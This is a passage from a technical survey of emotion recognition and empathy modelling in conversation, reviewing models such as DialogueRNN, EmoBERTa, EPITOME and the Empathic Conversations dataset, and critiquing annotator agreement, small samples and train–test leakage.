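The number of types grows with the square of the number of speakers. Some MELD dialogues have nine speakers, which would make 162 types, most with very few training examples. This may be one reason the gain over DialogueRNN was smaller on MELD.

Ghosal and colleagues give an example close to Keith's. The word "okay" looks neutral by itself, but their model correctly labelled one instance as frustration because of the turns around it. It missed another, "ok. yes", where the frustration was in the speaker's frown and high-pitched voice.

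Both this model and the best version of DialogueRNN use later turns. That works for studying a finished conversation, but a chatbot has to respond to Keith before he types his next message.

### One long input

Kim and Vossen (2021) removed most of this machinery in *EmoBERTa*. They gave RoBERTa the earlier turns, the current turn and the later turns as one text, with markers separating the current turn from the rest. They put the speaker's name in capitals before each turn, and added one earlier and one later turn at a time until the text reached RoBERTa's limit of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). A single new layer converts the vector at the first position into a probability for each emotion, and training adjusts the whole model.

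This design stores no state for Keith, so RoBERTa has to learn that the turns marked "KEITH" belong together. Its attention layers make this possible by letting every word draw on every other. Kim and Vossen examined the attention in twenty MELD turns. The vector used for the prediction attended strongly to the current speaker's name in all ten turns that the model classified correctly and in six of the ten it got wrong. The pattern is encouraging, but twenty turns are too few to prove much.

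### The best scores of 2025 and 2026

The next gains came from fine-tuning large language models. In *Do LLMs Feel?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen models with seven or eight billion weights. Before training, a larger model writes notes on the emotion the speaker is showing, what they may feel without showing it, and what sort of person they seem to be. The prompt contains these notes, the turn with a few before it, and three similar labelled turns from a bank of 36,712. Training starts with conversations in which emotions seldom change and moves on to harder ones. Fine-tuning without these extras scored 68.54 on IEMOCAP and 68.72 on MELD, and the extras raised these scores by 3.4 and 1.7 points.

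Prompting a model without training it on the task does less well. In *Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations*, Ben Khalifa, Bezançon and colleagues (2026) asked four openly downloadable models to name the emotion in each turn, given everything said before it. The best on MELD, LLaMA-70B, scored 62.8, below Kim and Vossen's much smaller 2021 model. None of the four is among the strongest models of 2026, which may do better. Qwen-32B scored zero on joy in MELD but .56 on happiness in another dataset, so the zero looks more like a problem with the answer format than an inability to recognise joy.

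| Model | Year | What it reads | IEMOCAP | MELD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 2018 | one turn | 48.18 | 55.02 |
| DialogueRNN | 2018 | whole conversation, a state per speaker | 62.75 | 57.03 |
| DialogueGCN | 2019 | whole conversation, links to ten turns either side | 64.18 | 58.10 |
| EmoBERTa | 2021 | window of turns with speaker names | 68.57 | 65.61 |
| LLM fine-tuned by Li and colleagues | 2025 | recent turns, notes, similar examples | 71.95 | 70.44 |
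| LLaMA-70B, prompted | 2026 | all earlier turns | not tested | 62.8 |

All of these models use only text. Adding sound and video helps on IEMOCAP but hardly on MELD. *CLEAR* (Zhu, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) combined the transcript with the speaker's voice and face and reached 77.07 on IEMOCAP, five points above Li and colleagues, but 70.07 on MELD, slightly below them. *From Generative to Discriminative* (2026) found the same contrast in macro F1. On IEMOCAP, a text-only language model scored 54.16 and the best speech model 76.69, while on MELD the text-only model scored 47.32 and the best speech model 43.33. IEMOCAP's studio actors can express a lot of emotion through their voices, whereas the sitcom writers behind MELD's dialogue seem to put the emotion into the lines.

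### Rare emotions, disputed labels and actors

Models with a weighted score near 70 still perform much better on some emotions than on others. The table compares the prompted LLaMA-70B with a trained model that uses text, sound and video, from *A Mixture-of-Experts Model for Multimodal Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (2026).

| Emotion in MELD | Test turns | Trained model, F1 | Prompted LLaMA-70B, F1 |
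|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1,256 | 81.3 | 72.2 |
| Joy | 402 | 65.4 | 59.8 |
| Anger | 345 | 62.5 | 55.6 |
| Surprise | 281 | 61.5 | 56.0 |
| Sadness | 208 | 50.3 | 47.3 |
| Disgust | 68 | 42.9 | 39.8 |
| Fear | 50 | 30.6 | 33.3 |

The trained model's weighted F1 works out at 69.8 and its macro F1 at 56.4. It leads the prompted model by seven points on weighted F1, and more than four of those points come from neutral turns. The prompted model is slightly ahead on fear. Much of the gain from training therefore comes from predicting more accurately when MELD's annotators label a turn neutral, which is useful for the benchmark but not obviously a better understanding of emotion.

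Rare emotions also make progress hard to measure. *Emotion Recognition in Multi-Speaker Conversations* (2025) reports a gain of 6.5 points on fear over the best earlier model. The test set has 50 fear turns, so the gain amounts to roughly three more turns classified correctly.

Ben Khalifa and colleagues argue that many of the remaining errors are not real errors, because people also disagree about the labels. They had four people relabel 200 turns from each of four datasets and counted the original label as a fifth opinion. The average pairwise kappa was .43 for MELD, .27 for IEMOCAP and .14 for EmoryNLP, another *Friends* dataset with subtler labels such as "peaceful" and "powerful". Agreement was strong in only 35% of cases, most of them neutral turns. People disagreed most where the speaker's intention was unclear or the turn contained no emotional word. All four models had difficulty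 with turns containing negations or exclamation marks, which suggests that part of the difficulty comes from the turns themselves.

They then counted a prediction as correct if it matched any of the five human labels, and accuracy on MELD rose as high as 93%. This test is very lenient, because if five people give a turn three different labels out of seven, a random guess passes 43% of the time, and "neutral" must pass very often. The result shows that the models seldom give a label no person would give, but it does not show that they read emotions as well as people do. The highest achievable accuracy is also higher than the low agreement between individuals suggests, because a majority vote of three people is steadier than any one person's label.

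Both benchmarks also consist of acted speech. Actors and scriptwriters want the audience to notice an emotion, while people in real conversations often hide theirs. The scripts of *Friends*, the source of MELD, are also widely available online. Li and colleagues suspect that a newer model did better on MELD, but worse on IEMOCAP, partly because it had seen the scripts in training. The difference on MELD was only 0.7 points, so this is weak evidence. The scripts don't include the annotators' labels, but a model trained on them would have seen what happens next in a scene.

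### EPITOME: empathy in a reply

Earlier turns provide evidence about a turn's emotion, but empathy is defined in relation to them, because a reply is empathic towards something another person has said. Sharma, Miner and colleagues (2020) built a labelling scheme, EPITOME, around this idea in *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support*. Their data are 10,143 pairs of a post by someone seeking support and a reply by a volunteer without training in therapy. The pairs come from TalkLife, a peer-support network, and from mental health forums on Reddit.

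The scheme rates each reply from 0 (none) to 2 (strong) on three ways of communicating empathy. The examples are replies to the post "I am about to have an anxiety attack."

| Mechanism | Weak (1) | Strong (2) |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions: expressing warmth, compassion or concern | "Everything will be fine" | "I feel really sad for you" |
| Interpretations: communicating an understanding of what the person feels | "I understand how you feel" | "This must be terrifying" |
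| Explorations: asking about feelings the person has not mentioned | "What happened?" | "Are you feeling alone right now?" |

A reply that only gives advice or information scores 0 on emotional reactions, interpretations and explorations, and Keith's remark about smoke alarms presumably would too. Emotional reactions are the closest to Batson's empathy. Interpretations and explorations are nearer to cognitive empathy, which Sharma and colleagues thought earlier language research had neglected. All three are forms of observed empathy. Sharma and colleagues considered it ethically risky to ask people in distress to rate the replies they received.

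Eight crowd workers labelled the replies after 30 minutes to an hour of phone training and feedback on 50 to 100 practice posts. Their average pairwise kappa was .69, which is high for empathy, although experts who later applied the scheme agreed much less. The workers also highlighted the words in each reply that justified their rating. For example, in "That must be terrible! I'm here for you", the first sentence justifies a rating of strong interpretation.

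The model has two copies of RoBERTa, one for the seeker's post and one for the reply. Sharma and colleagues first trained them further on millions of unlabelled TalkLife posts and replies. Each copy produces one vector per token, which gives two tables of numbers, S for the post and R for the reply. An attention step then lets each word of the reply draw on the post:

$$A=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{R\,S^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)S,\qquad H=R+A$$

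The product of R and S contains a score for every pair of a reply word and a post word. Dividing by the square root of d, the vector length (768), keeps the scores in a manageable range, and the softmax turns them into weights. If the reply is "This must be terrifying", the model can give "anxiety attack" most of the weight for "terrifying" and add that phrase's vectors to the word's own. One output layer uses H to predict the level, 0, 1 or 2, and another uses it to predict whether each word of the reply belongs to the justification. Training minimises the error on both tasks, counting the justification error half as much. Each of the three mechanisms has its own model.

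| TalkLife replies | Share rated "none" | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions | 52% | 79.9% | 74.3 |
| Interpretations | 78% | 87.5% | 67.5 |
| Explorations | 73% | 86.9% | 73.5 |

The results on Reddit were similar, with interpretations again the lowest at 62.6. Accuracy is a poor guide here because so many replies are rated "none". A simple recurrent baseline reached 73.4% accuracy on explorations with a macro F1 of 28.2, the same scores as a model that always answers "none". RoBERTa without the paired design was a much stronger baseline, and the full model beat it by 4 points of macro F1 on average. Interpretations are hard partly because only 178 of the 7,062 TalkLife replies contain a weak one.

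On TalkLife, the words the model marked as justification overlapped with the annotators' highlights at an F1 of 65 to 68, depending on the mechanism. Sharma and colleagues want these phrases to explain the model's decisions, and the phrases could help a volunteer see which words came across as warm. But they are weaker explanations than they seem, because the model learns to mark what annotators would mark, and those words may not be the ones that produced its rating.

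The errors suggest that the model relies a good deal on typical phrasing. It mislabeled "You are not alone" as a strong interpretation and "Do you want to talk?" as an exploration, and it sometimes missed a short "Sorry to hear that!" at the start of a long list of advice.

Sharma and colleagues then scored 235,000 TalkLife exchanges. The average reply got 1.09 out of a possible 6, and volunteers' emotional reactions fell by 36% over three years. Seekers gave 45% more likes to strongly empathic replies than to replies with no empathy. Strong explorations got 44% fewer likes but 47% more replies, perhaps because people answer a question rather than like it. Likes are the closest measure of perceived empathy in these data, and they clearly do not match the annotators' ratings in every respect.

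### What context, speaker identity and commonsense each added

In an ablation test, researchers remove a component, retrain the model and compare the scores to see what the component contributes. The table shows how many points of weighted F1 each kind of information added.

| Information | Model | IEMOCAP | MELD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrounding turns | EmoBERTa | +12.48 | +2.15 |
| Speaker names | EmoBERTa | +3.40 | +0.54 |
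| A state for each speaker | DialogueRNN | +4.33 | not tested |
| Speakers in the link types | DialogueGCN | +3.15 | not tested |

Context matters most, but it matters far more on IEMOCAP than on MELD. This is surprising because Ghosal and colleagues describe emotion in MELD as highly dependent on context, since its turns are short and seldom contain emotional words. About 42% of MELD's turns have fewer than five words. Yet RoBERTa given a single MELD turn scores 63.46, over five points more than DialogueGCN given the whole conversation. One explanation is that short turns in MELD are often neutral, so a model can guess "neutral" without the context and be right. Another is that the information that decides the label is in the video.

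It is not clear how much context is enough. DialogueGCN's score on IEMOCAP rose as the window grew, from 55.80 with no neighbouring turns to 59.41 with four on each side, 62.48 with eight and 64.18 with ten. But *Context-Dependent Embedding Utterance Representations for Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (2023) varied the number of earlier turns that RoBERTa read and got the best results with three. EmoBERTa did better on IEMOCAP with earlier turns only (68.57) than with turns from both sides (67.42), probably because the later turns took up space that earlier ones could have filled.

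In EPITOME, removing the seeker's post lowered macro F1 by an average of 3.1 points and accuracy by less than one point. Most ratings can therefore be predicted from the reply alone, even though the scheme defines empathy in relation to the post. *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language* (2025) cites a 2023 finding that models tend to ignore what the seeker wrote. When Sharma and colleagues replaced the attention step with concatenation of the two texts' vectors, macro F1 for emotional reactions on Reddit fell from 74.5 to 52.7, far below the 71.5 of a model that never saw the post. A drop that large looks more like a failed training run than a measure of what attention contributes.

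Speaker identity adds a few points on IEMOCAP. Kim and Vossen had to invent names for the actors, and the two in the test set do not appear in training, so the gain cannot come from learning who tends to be angry. The names must help by showing which turns belong to the same person. For MELD, Poria and colleagues support the influence of other speakers with attention weights. In 63% of DialogueRNN's correct predictions, the earlier turn with the most attention came from someone else. But MELD dialogues average 2.6 speakers, so about 60% of earlier turns would come from someone else if the speakers talked equally often.

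Readers know from common sense that someone who receives a compliment will probably feel flattered. *COSMIC* (Ghosal, Majumder and colleagues, 2020) takes this kind of knowledge from COMET, a language model trained on a large collection of everyday inferences. For each turn, COMET produces five vectors, which represent the speaker's likely intention, the effect on the speaker and on the listeners, and the reaction of each. These feed into GRUs much like DialogueRNN's, along with word vectors from RoBERTa. The full model scored 65.28 on IEMOCAP and 65.21 on MELD, and removing all five vectors lowered those scores by 2.23 and 0.93 points. Knowledge about the speaker mattered more than knowledge about the listeners.

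Even these gains may slightly overstate the value of commonsense knowledge. DialogueRNN with RoBERTa vectors and no commonsense scored 64.76 on IEMOCAP, half a point below the full model. Ghosal and colleagues themselves call the improvement "not very substantial". Li and colleagues use a language model to write notes on what a speaker shows and may be hiding, which supply a similar kind of knowledge. Without the retrieved examples, these notes improved their system's score by 1.2 points on IEMOCAP and 0.6 on MELD.

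## The Empathic Conversations dataset of 2022: one conversation, several measures of empathy

Sharma and colleagues used likes to judge how a reply had come across, because they thought it too risky to ask people in distress. Omitaomu and colleagues avoided this risk by having two strangers discuss somebody else's misfortune, so that each could rate the other's empathy afterwards. They also collected self-reports and outside annotations for the same conversations, which let them compare the measures with one another.

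### Collecting the conversations

The researchers chose the 100 articles that had drawn the most empathy and distress from Buechel and colleagues' readers. Then 110 people on Amazon's crowdsourcing site took an entry survey about their background, personality and trait empathy, and wrote responses to five articles. The researchers invited back the 92 they judged had done this properly, and 75 people, all in the United States, took part in the conversations.

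For each conversation, two workers read the same article. Each filled in Batson's scale and wrote a short essay, as Buechel and colleagues' participants had done. They then chatted by text for half an hour on average and rated each other's empathy afterwards. Five pairs discussed each article, which gives 500 conversations, 1,000 essays and 1,000 ratings of a partner. The conversations took place between June and November 2019, before workers could easily use a chatbot to write their side.

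In one conversation about an article on cancer, both people had reported high empathy. The first person wrote about how tough the illness is, and the second agreed that it can strike people of any class. In another conversation about the same article, both people had reported low empathy, and the second person called the article "interesting" and suggested that the lack of a cure was "probably deliberate". Omitaomu and colleagues picked these examples to show a contrast, and most conversations are harder to tell apart.

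The researchers then paid workers from the same pool to rate the turns. As Barriere, Sedoc and colleagues (2023) explain in *Findings of WASSA 2023 Shared Task on Empathy, Emotion and Personality Detection*, three workers rated each turn and could see the turns before it. They rated observed empathy, emotional intensity and polarity, and self-disclosure, which is how much a turn helps the reader get to know its writer. Each worker rated a whole conversation for one of these qualities at a time, because this gave the best agreement in pilot tests. Under 3% of the ratings came from someone who had taken part in the conversation.

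Omitaomu and colleagues report 5,821 turns, while Barriere and colleagues report 11,176 for the same 500 conversations. The two papers probably count turns differently. The "first three turns" of the cancer conversations contain six messages, so Omitaomu and colleagues seem to count a remark and its answer as one turn, at least some of the time.

### How well the annotators agreed

| Quality rated, turn by turn | Average Krippendorff's alpha |
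|---|---|
| Observed empathy | .274 |
| Self-disclosure | .335 |
| Emotional intensity | .389 |
| Emotional polarity | .442 |

All four figures are far below the usual thresholds, and empathy is the lowest. Omitaomu and colleagues say that workers had different ideas of what empathy and self-disclosure meant, and that the main difficulty was finding a wording everyone understood in the same way. Trained research assistants had the same trouble. They did much better at sorting turns by type, such as opinion or agreement. After training, they matched 92% of the time on this task, though that figure doesn't correct for chance.

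The figures are also low because of how the researchers calculated them. Alpha is 1 minus a ratio, which compares how much annotators differ on the same turn with how much any two ratings in the set differ:

$$\alpha = 1-\frac{D_{\text{same turn}}}{D_{\text{any two ratings}}}$$

Suppose two annotators rate a cold conversation of two turns, giving the opening turn 1 and 2 and the reply 2 and 1. They also rate a warm conversation, giving 4 and 5, then 5 and 4. In both conversations, the average squared difference between ratings of the same turn is 1. The average squared difference between any two ratings within a conversation is only 0.67, so alpha is 1 − 1/0.67 = −0.5 for each conversation. When all eight ratings are pooled, this average rises to 5.71, and alpha is about 0.8.

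Omitaomu and colleagues calculated alpha within each conversation and averaged the results. The averages show that annotators struggled to identify the more empathic turns within a conversation, though they might still have been fairly good at telling empathic conversations from unempathic ones.

The researchers report that all four alphas rise above .7 when they filter the ratings by how far each lies from the average and, it seems, pool the conversations. They left these figures out of their results table, and wrote in a footnote that they regard the practice as "alpha hacking" and leave the choice to users of the data.

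Their caution about the filtering seems right. If three people rate a turn 1, 2 and 5, dropping the 5 improves agreement whether that person was careless or had noticed something the others missed. Pooling is easier to defend, since it is reasonable to ask how conversations differ. The researchers made both changes at once, so there is no way to tell how much each contributed to the rise.

### Four views of the same person

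The next table compares what people felt after reading the article with how their partner rated them after the chat.

| Correlation with the partner's rating | Person who opened the chat | The other person |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reported empathy | .125 | .35 |
| Distress | .125 | .262 |

Observed empathy correlated at .13 with the partner's rating and had no significant correlation with self-reported empathy. So a person's own feelings account for at most about 12% of the variance in how empathic they seemed, and less than 2% for the opener.

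It isn't clear why the openers' feelings matched their partners' ratings less well. Omitaomu and colleagues note that openers were less empathic on average, probably because whoever finished the article and survey first started the chat. A lower average doesn't by itself weaken a correlation, but hurried questionnaire answers would. The gap between .125 and .35 could also be due to chance. Such a gap would be very unlikely with 500 independent conversations but quite ordinary with 75, and the effective sample size here is somewhere in between because the same 75 people took part repeatedly.

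To explain why the correlations are low, the researchers point to *Do People Know What They're Like in the Moment?* (Sun and Vazire, 2019), in which 248 people wore an audio recorder for a week and reported on their own behaviour four times a day. Sun and Vazire compared these reports with observers' ratings of the recordings. People had a good sense of how extraverted or conscientious they were being, but there was weaker evidence that they knew how agreeable they were being, and agreeableness is probably the trait closest to empathy.

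People misjudging themselves may be part of the explanation, but the correlations could be low even if they didn't. On Batson's scale, readers rate how they feel about the victim in the article, and nobody in the study had to guess how they came across. A person can feel compassion without showing it and know that they aren't showing it.

Outsiders are poor at identifying a writer's emotions even when they answer the same question as the writer. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, asked 123 social media users to label the emotions in 729 of their own posts, choosing from 27 emotions and "neutral". Six strangers labelled each post from the same list. The kappa between the strangers' majority vote and the writer's labels ranged from 0 to .45, depending on the emotion. Part of the disagreement must come from the long list, since two people can reasonably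 choose different words for the same mood. But annotators of the writer's own age group, gender and race agreed with the writer more than others did, which suggests that some of the disagreement comes from misreading the writer.

A small face-to-face study suggests that a listener's lasting traits may matter more to the speaker than the listener's momentary feelings. In *Are You Really Empathic?*, Hasan, Hossain and colleagues (2025) had speakers tell a listener about an emotional event in their own lives, then had both fill in questionnaires. Speakers gave higher ratings to listeners with high trait empathy, especially for showing care and putting them at ease. Ratings of whether the listener had fully understood did not differ significantly, and the listeners' state empathy made no reliable difference to any rating. The study had 34 pairs but only 15 different listeners, so a single well-liked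 listener could have produced much of the result. The small number of listeners also makes the effect sizes very imprecise, although the researchers argue that effect sizes depend less on sample size than significance tests do.

Omitaomu and colleagues similarly found that people who scored higher on the perspective-taking and empathic concern parts of the Interpersonal Reactivity Index got higher ratings from their partners, while those who scored higher on its personal distress part got lower ones.

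### Why one empathy score is not enough

Suppose a program outputs a single "empathy" score that matches the annotators' ratings perfectly. Judging by these data, that score would correlate at only .13 with how empathic the person seemed to their partner, and would be almost unrelated to what the person felt.

Noise in the ratings partly explains the low correlation. Nobody measured the reliability of the partner's single rating, but suppose it is .5, and that the observed empathy scores, averaged over a person's turns, have a reliability of .7. Correcting for attenuation would then raise the correlation from .13 to .22. The ratings would have to be much less reliable than this before we could conclude that the annotators and the partners were measuring the same thing.

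*The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language* tested the same idea with models. The researchers took 18 prediction tasks from nine datasets, including the turn ratings from *Empathic Conversations*, the news-story messages and EPITOME. For each of the 306 pairs of tasks, they trained a model on one task, adapted it to the other, and checked whether it did better than a model trained on the second task alone. Significant gains were rare, and significant losses were much more common.

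The losses are better evidence that the labels conflict than a lack of gains would be, because the underlying language model, RoBERTa, may already have learned whatever the tasks share. Tasks whose labels named a specific part of empathy, such as a particular kind of supportive question, were less likely to cause losses than tasks with one broad rating. Two of the researchers scored how precisely each dataset defined empathy and how directly its labels matched the definition. These scores were better than text similarity at predicting whether training would carry over.

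### Which words go with a good rating

Omitaomu and colleagues also looked for simple features of a person's messages that went with a high rating from the partner.

| Feature | Correlation with perceived empathy |
|---|---|
| Pronoun use | .468 |
| Word frequency | .291 |
| Number of words | .074 |
| Determiners (such as "the" and "this") | −.051 |

Word counts averaged 249 and ranged from 52 to 1,010, and writing more hardly helped people seem empathic. Pronoun use had the largest correlation in the analysis, well above that for the person's own feelings. Omitaomu and colleagues think this is because people who connected the article to their own lives used more pronouns and seemed more empathic.

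That is plausible, but they do not say which pronouns mattered. "I" and "my" would fit their explanation, while "she" and "they" would suggest attention to the victim, which is closer to what Yaden and colleagues linked to compassion on Facebook. Omitaomu and colleagues also do not define word frequency, so the .291 is hard to interpret.

There is also reason to doubt that .468 would hold up on new conversations. In *The Illusion of Empathy*, Liu, Giorgi and colleagues (2024) trained a model on the frequency of some 1,500 words in the same conversations, and its predictions correlated at only .17 with the partners' ratings. Common pronouns must have been among those words. The model had a strong penalty on large weights, which may have weakened the effect of any one group of words. Even so, one would expect a link as strong as .468 to produce better predictions.

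### What 75 people can support

The researchers compared nine personality and trait-empathy scores with seven measures from the conversations. People high in openness reported more empathy and got higher ratings from their partners, but annotators saw less empathy in their turns. A study could therefore conclude that open people are either more empathic or less empathic, depending on which measure it used.

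Some of the other results are uncertain because the paper's text contradicts its table of results. Omitaomu and colleagues write that extroversion and agreeableness do most to raise perceived empathy, but in the table, openness and conscientiousness raise it and the other two traits have no effect on it. They also write that emotional stability has no discernible effect, while the table links it to higher self-reported empathy and lower distress.

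More educated people reported more empathy and distress, and their partners rated them as more empathic. Women reported more distress than men, and their partners rated them .19 higher on empathy, but the researchers also say that education was the only background factor with a significant effect on partner ratings. People over 35 reported less empathy and distress, although annotators saw stronger emotion in what they wrote. The sample was too small to compare racial groups, and 56 of the 75 people were white.

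The sample size for such comparisons is 75 people, not a thousand ratings, because a person's education or openness is the same in every conversation they have. With 75 people, a correlation has to reach about .23 to be significant at the 5% level, even before correcting for testing dozens of combinations. Real effects smaller than that would mostly go unnoticed.

The 75 people also contributed unequally. They averaged 13 conversations each, but one had a single conversation and another had 88, more than one in six of the total. That person weighs heavily in every average unless the analysis allows for it. In a later study, Liu and colleagues allowed for repeated raters by including each person's identity in the statistical model. Omitaomu and colleagues used a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data many times, but they do not say whether they resampled people or individual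 ratings. Resampling ratings would make the results look more certain than they are.

Repeated pairings may also have affected the ratings. There were only 251 different pairs, and one pair talked 11 times. The researchers say participants did not know they had met before, though some referred to articles from earlier conversations. A partner's style could also have become familiar after several chats.

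All the articles were bad news, and the workers knew this in advance, so the data don't cover empathy with another person's happiness. Workers received a dollar per conversation, plus a bonus of up to two dollars for a longer one. They were also asked to express their empathy in the chat. The researchers acknowledge that some reactions may have been made up. Someone who feels little but wants to do the job well has good reason to sound kind, which would by itself weaken the link between feelings and ratings.

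Partners, too, gave mostly ratings near the top of the scale. The model that Liu and colleagues trained on these ratings predicted an average of about 6 out of 7 for new speakers. Its heavy penalty pulls predictions towards the average of the training data, so the partners' average was probably close to 6. With so many ratings of 6 and 7, much of the remaining variation may come from how readily each partner gives a 7, which the rated person's messages could not predict.

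## The 2022 baseline models and how far their scores can be trusted

Along with the conversations, Omitaomu and colleagues published models that predict the annotators' ratings of each turn, the partner's rating after the chat, and the writer's own empathy and distress. Later competitions on the same data used one of these models as their baseline, so it matters how the models achieved their scores.

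### A recurrent network with attention

The smaller model starts from fastText vectors of 300 numbers per word. FastText also learns vectors for fragments of words, so it can give even a misspelling such as "lukemia" a sensible vector. One GRU processes the turn from left to right and another processes it from right to left. At each word t, the model joins their two vectors into one, h, which reflects the words on both sides.

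Averaging these vectors would give "so" as much influence as "sad". Attention replaces the plain average with a weighted one, and the model learns how to set the weights. Omitaomu and colleagues do not print their equations, but the usual form comes from Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification*:

$$u_t=\tanh(Wh_t+b),\qquad \alpha_t=\frac{\exp(u_t^{\top}v)}{\sum_k\exp(u_k^{\top}v)},\qquad s=\sum_t\alpha_t h_t$$

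The model learns W, b and v during training. The first equation transforms each word's vector, and the tanh function keeps every number in the result between −1 and 1. Multiplying u by v gives the word's relevance score. The fraction is the softmax function again, and s is the weighted average.

Suppose the words of "so sad for her" get relevance scores of 0, 2, 0 and 1. Their exponentials are 1, 7.39, 1 and 2.72. Dividing each by their sum, 12.11, gives weights of .08, .61, .08 and .22. The vector for the whole phrase consists mostly of "sad", with some of "her".

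Three ordinary layers convert s into a prediction. Omitaomu and colleagues trained this network with cross-entropy, an error measure designed for choosing between categories, but they do not explain how they applied it to averaged ratings such as 3.67. Cross-entropy penalizes predicting 1 for a turn rated 5 no more than predicting 4, so it is an odd choice for a rating scale and may have put the network at a disadvantage.

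They also trained a second version of the network that predicts each rating of a turn from the turn's words and the annotators' other ratings of it. To predict observed empathy, for example, it receives the words and the ratings for emotional intensity, polarity and self-disclosure.

### RoBERTa

The larger model is RoBERTa-base, which has twelve layers and represents each token with 768 numbers. RoBERTa places a special marker at the start of every input. The marker has no meaning of its own, but by the last layer its vector combines information from all the words and can serve as a summary of the turn. The regression output turns this vector into a score.

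Omitaomu and colleagues fine-tuned all of RoBERTa for ten passes through the training data, using squared error and a learning rate one tenth of the recurrent network's. RoBERTa's main advantage is that it had already learned much of how words affect one another before this training. The recurrent network has to learn this from about 4,000 turns, because FastText gives "sad" the same vector wherever it occurs.

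### The scores

For the turn-level labels, the researchers randomly split 5,821 turns into 70% for training, 15% for development and 15% (about 873 turns) for testing. The scores are Pearson correlations.

| Model | Observed empathy | Emotional intensity | Emotional polarity | Self-disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, text only | .575 | .369 | .339 | .370 |
| Recurrent network with the other ratings | .613 | .706 | .609 | .638 |
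| RoBERTa, text only | .771 | .814 | .812 | .769 |

RoBERTa scored highest on every label. The text-only recurrent network's results, in the first row, are strange because it did best on empathy, the label on which annotators agreed least. RoBERTa scored about as well on self-disclosure as on empathy, and better on intensity and polarity, so the text must contain the information needed to predict all three. The recurrent network's low scores on those labels look more like a result of weak training than evidence that the labels are hard to predict.

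The researchers also trained the recurrent network on whole conversations to predict the partner's rating, and fine-tuned RoBERTa on the essays people wrote before chatting. They used 60% of the essays for training, 10% for development and 30% for testing.

| Label | Model | r |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived empathy, "Person 1" | Recurrent network | .268 |
| Perceived empathy, "Person 2" | Recurrent network | .115 |
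| Self-reported empathy | RoBERTa | .560 |
| Distress | RoBERTa | .665 |

### Annotators' ratings as inputs

The second version of the recurrent network predicts one human rating of a turn from three other human ratings of the same turn. Its gains therefore show that the four ratings are correlated, but the network doesn't help score new conversations. People would first have to rate every turn for three qualities, and it would be easier to have them rate the fourth as well.

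The ratings are probably correlated partly because a single turn, such as "I cried when I read about her", can be emotional, negative, revealing and empathic at once. The same worker could also rate one conversation for several qualities in separate tasks, so a worker who liked a speaker may have rated that speaker generously on all of them.

Omitaomu and colleagues conclude that emotion, polarity and self-disclosure improve the modelling of empathy. Adding these ratings raised the empathy score by only .038, while the scores for the other three labels rose by .268 to .337 with added ratings. The researchers note that empathy was one of the added ratings in all three cases, and suggest testing its effect separately.

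Correlations are symmetric, so if the empathy rating alone had raised the prediction of intensity to about .70, the intensity rating should have raised the prediction of empathy to about .70 too. In the table, the prediction of empathy reached only .613. If both networks used their added ratings about equally well, polarity and self-disclosure must have supplied a good part of the gain for intensity.

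A simple test is missing, which is a regression on the three ratings without the text. If it scored .60 for empathy, the network would have gained almost nothing from the words.

Experiments on a related task show that conclusions can change when models receive human labels. In *Information-Matched Auditing of Conversational Emotion-Shift Forecasting*, Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026) tried to predict whether the next turn would have a different emotion from the current one. Their baseline was a table of how often one emotion follows another in the training data. They scored models by the chance of ranking a turn followed by a shift above one that isn't, where random guessing scores .50.

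In one condition, neither the models nor the baseline received the annotators' labels, and the baseline used a classifier's prediction of the current emotion. All six neural models beat it on MELD, the *Friends* data, the best by .041. In the other condition, both the models and the baseline received the annotators' label for the current turn, and the baseline beat all six models by .032 to .064. Wen and colleagues present the second condition as a way to diagnose what the models add, and do not claim that it reflects real use.

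The comparison in the 2022 table gives the recurrent network an advantage, since it had three human ratings that RoBERTa lacked, but RoBERTa still beat it on all four labels. The researchers report no results for RoBERTa with those ratings.

### The same conversation in training and testing

Omitaomu and colleagues split the turns at random and do not mention keeping the turns of one conversation together. With about twelve turns per conversation and 70% of turns in training, on average a test turn has seven or eight turns from the same conversation in the training set. The chance that it has none is a few in a million.

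Turns from one conversation share a topic, two writers and, for each quality, a set of annotators. A model can use any of these to guess the rating without learning what makes a turn empathic.

In an invented example, annotators rate a chat about a fire as warmer throughout than a chat about a drought. The random split puts two turns from each chat in training. Both fire turns are rated 4, and both drought turns are rated 2. A model might learn only that turns mentioning smoke score 4 and turns mentioning rain score 2.

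| Test turn | Rating | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Fire, an especially warm remark | 5 | 4 |
| Fire, a flat remark | 3 | 4 |
| Drought, a warm remark | 3 | 2 |
| Drought, a flat remark | 1 | 2 |

The correlation is .71, but the model gives the warm and flat remarks in each chat the same score, so it has not learned what distinguishes them. It would have no basis for scoring a new chat about a flood, or might score the turns as if they were about the drought because they mention rain. Testing the model on whole conversations held out of training would reveal this.

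This kind of error is called leakage, because information about the test data leaks into training. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, surveyed reports of it affecting 329 papers in 17 fields. In research on predicting civil wars, complex models had seemed much better than logistic regression, a far older method, but they did not do substantively better once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the leaks.

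Emotion research has similar problems. According to *EMO-SUPERB* (2024), a benchmark for recognising emotion in speech, half of the earlier studies on IEMOCAP split its speakers at random between training and test data, although recordings of one speaker often contain their partner's voice. *The Neighbour's Label* (Amini, Chapariniya and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 78 studies of models that read a stretch of dialogue, and 22 did not make clear whether they had split the data by dialogue or by a smaller unit.

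It is harder to say how much the random split raised the 2022 scores. The most worrying evidence comes from *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019), which examined three datasets written by crowd workers. Geva and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, then tested it on examples by workers whose writing it had not seen. On a set of science questions, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower for the new workers than on a random split of the same size. BERT could also identify the questions written by the most prolific worker, who had written 24% of them, with an F1 of .80.

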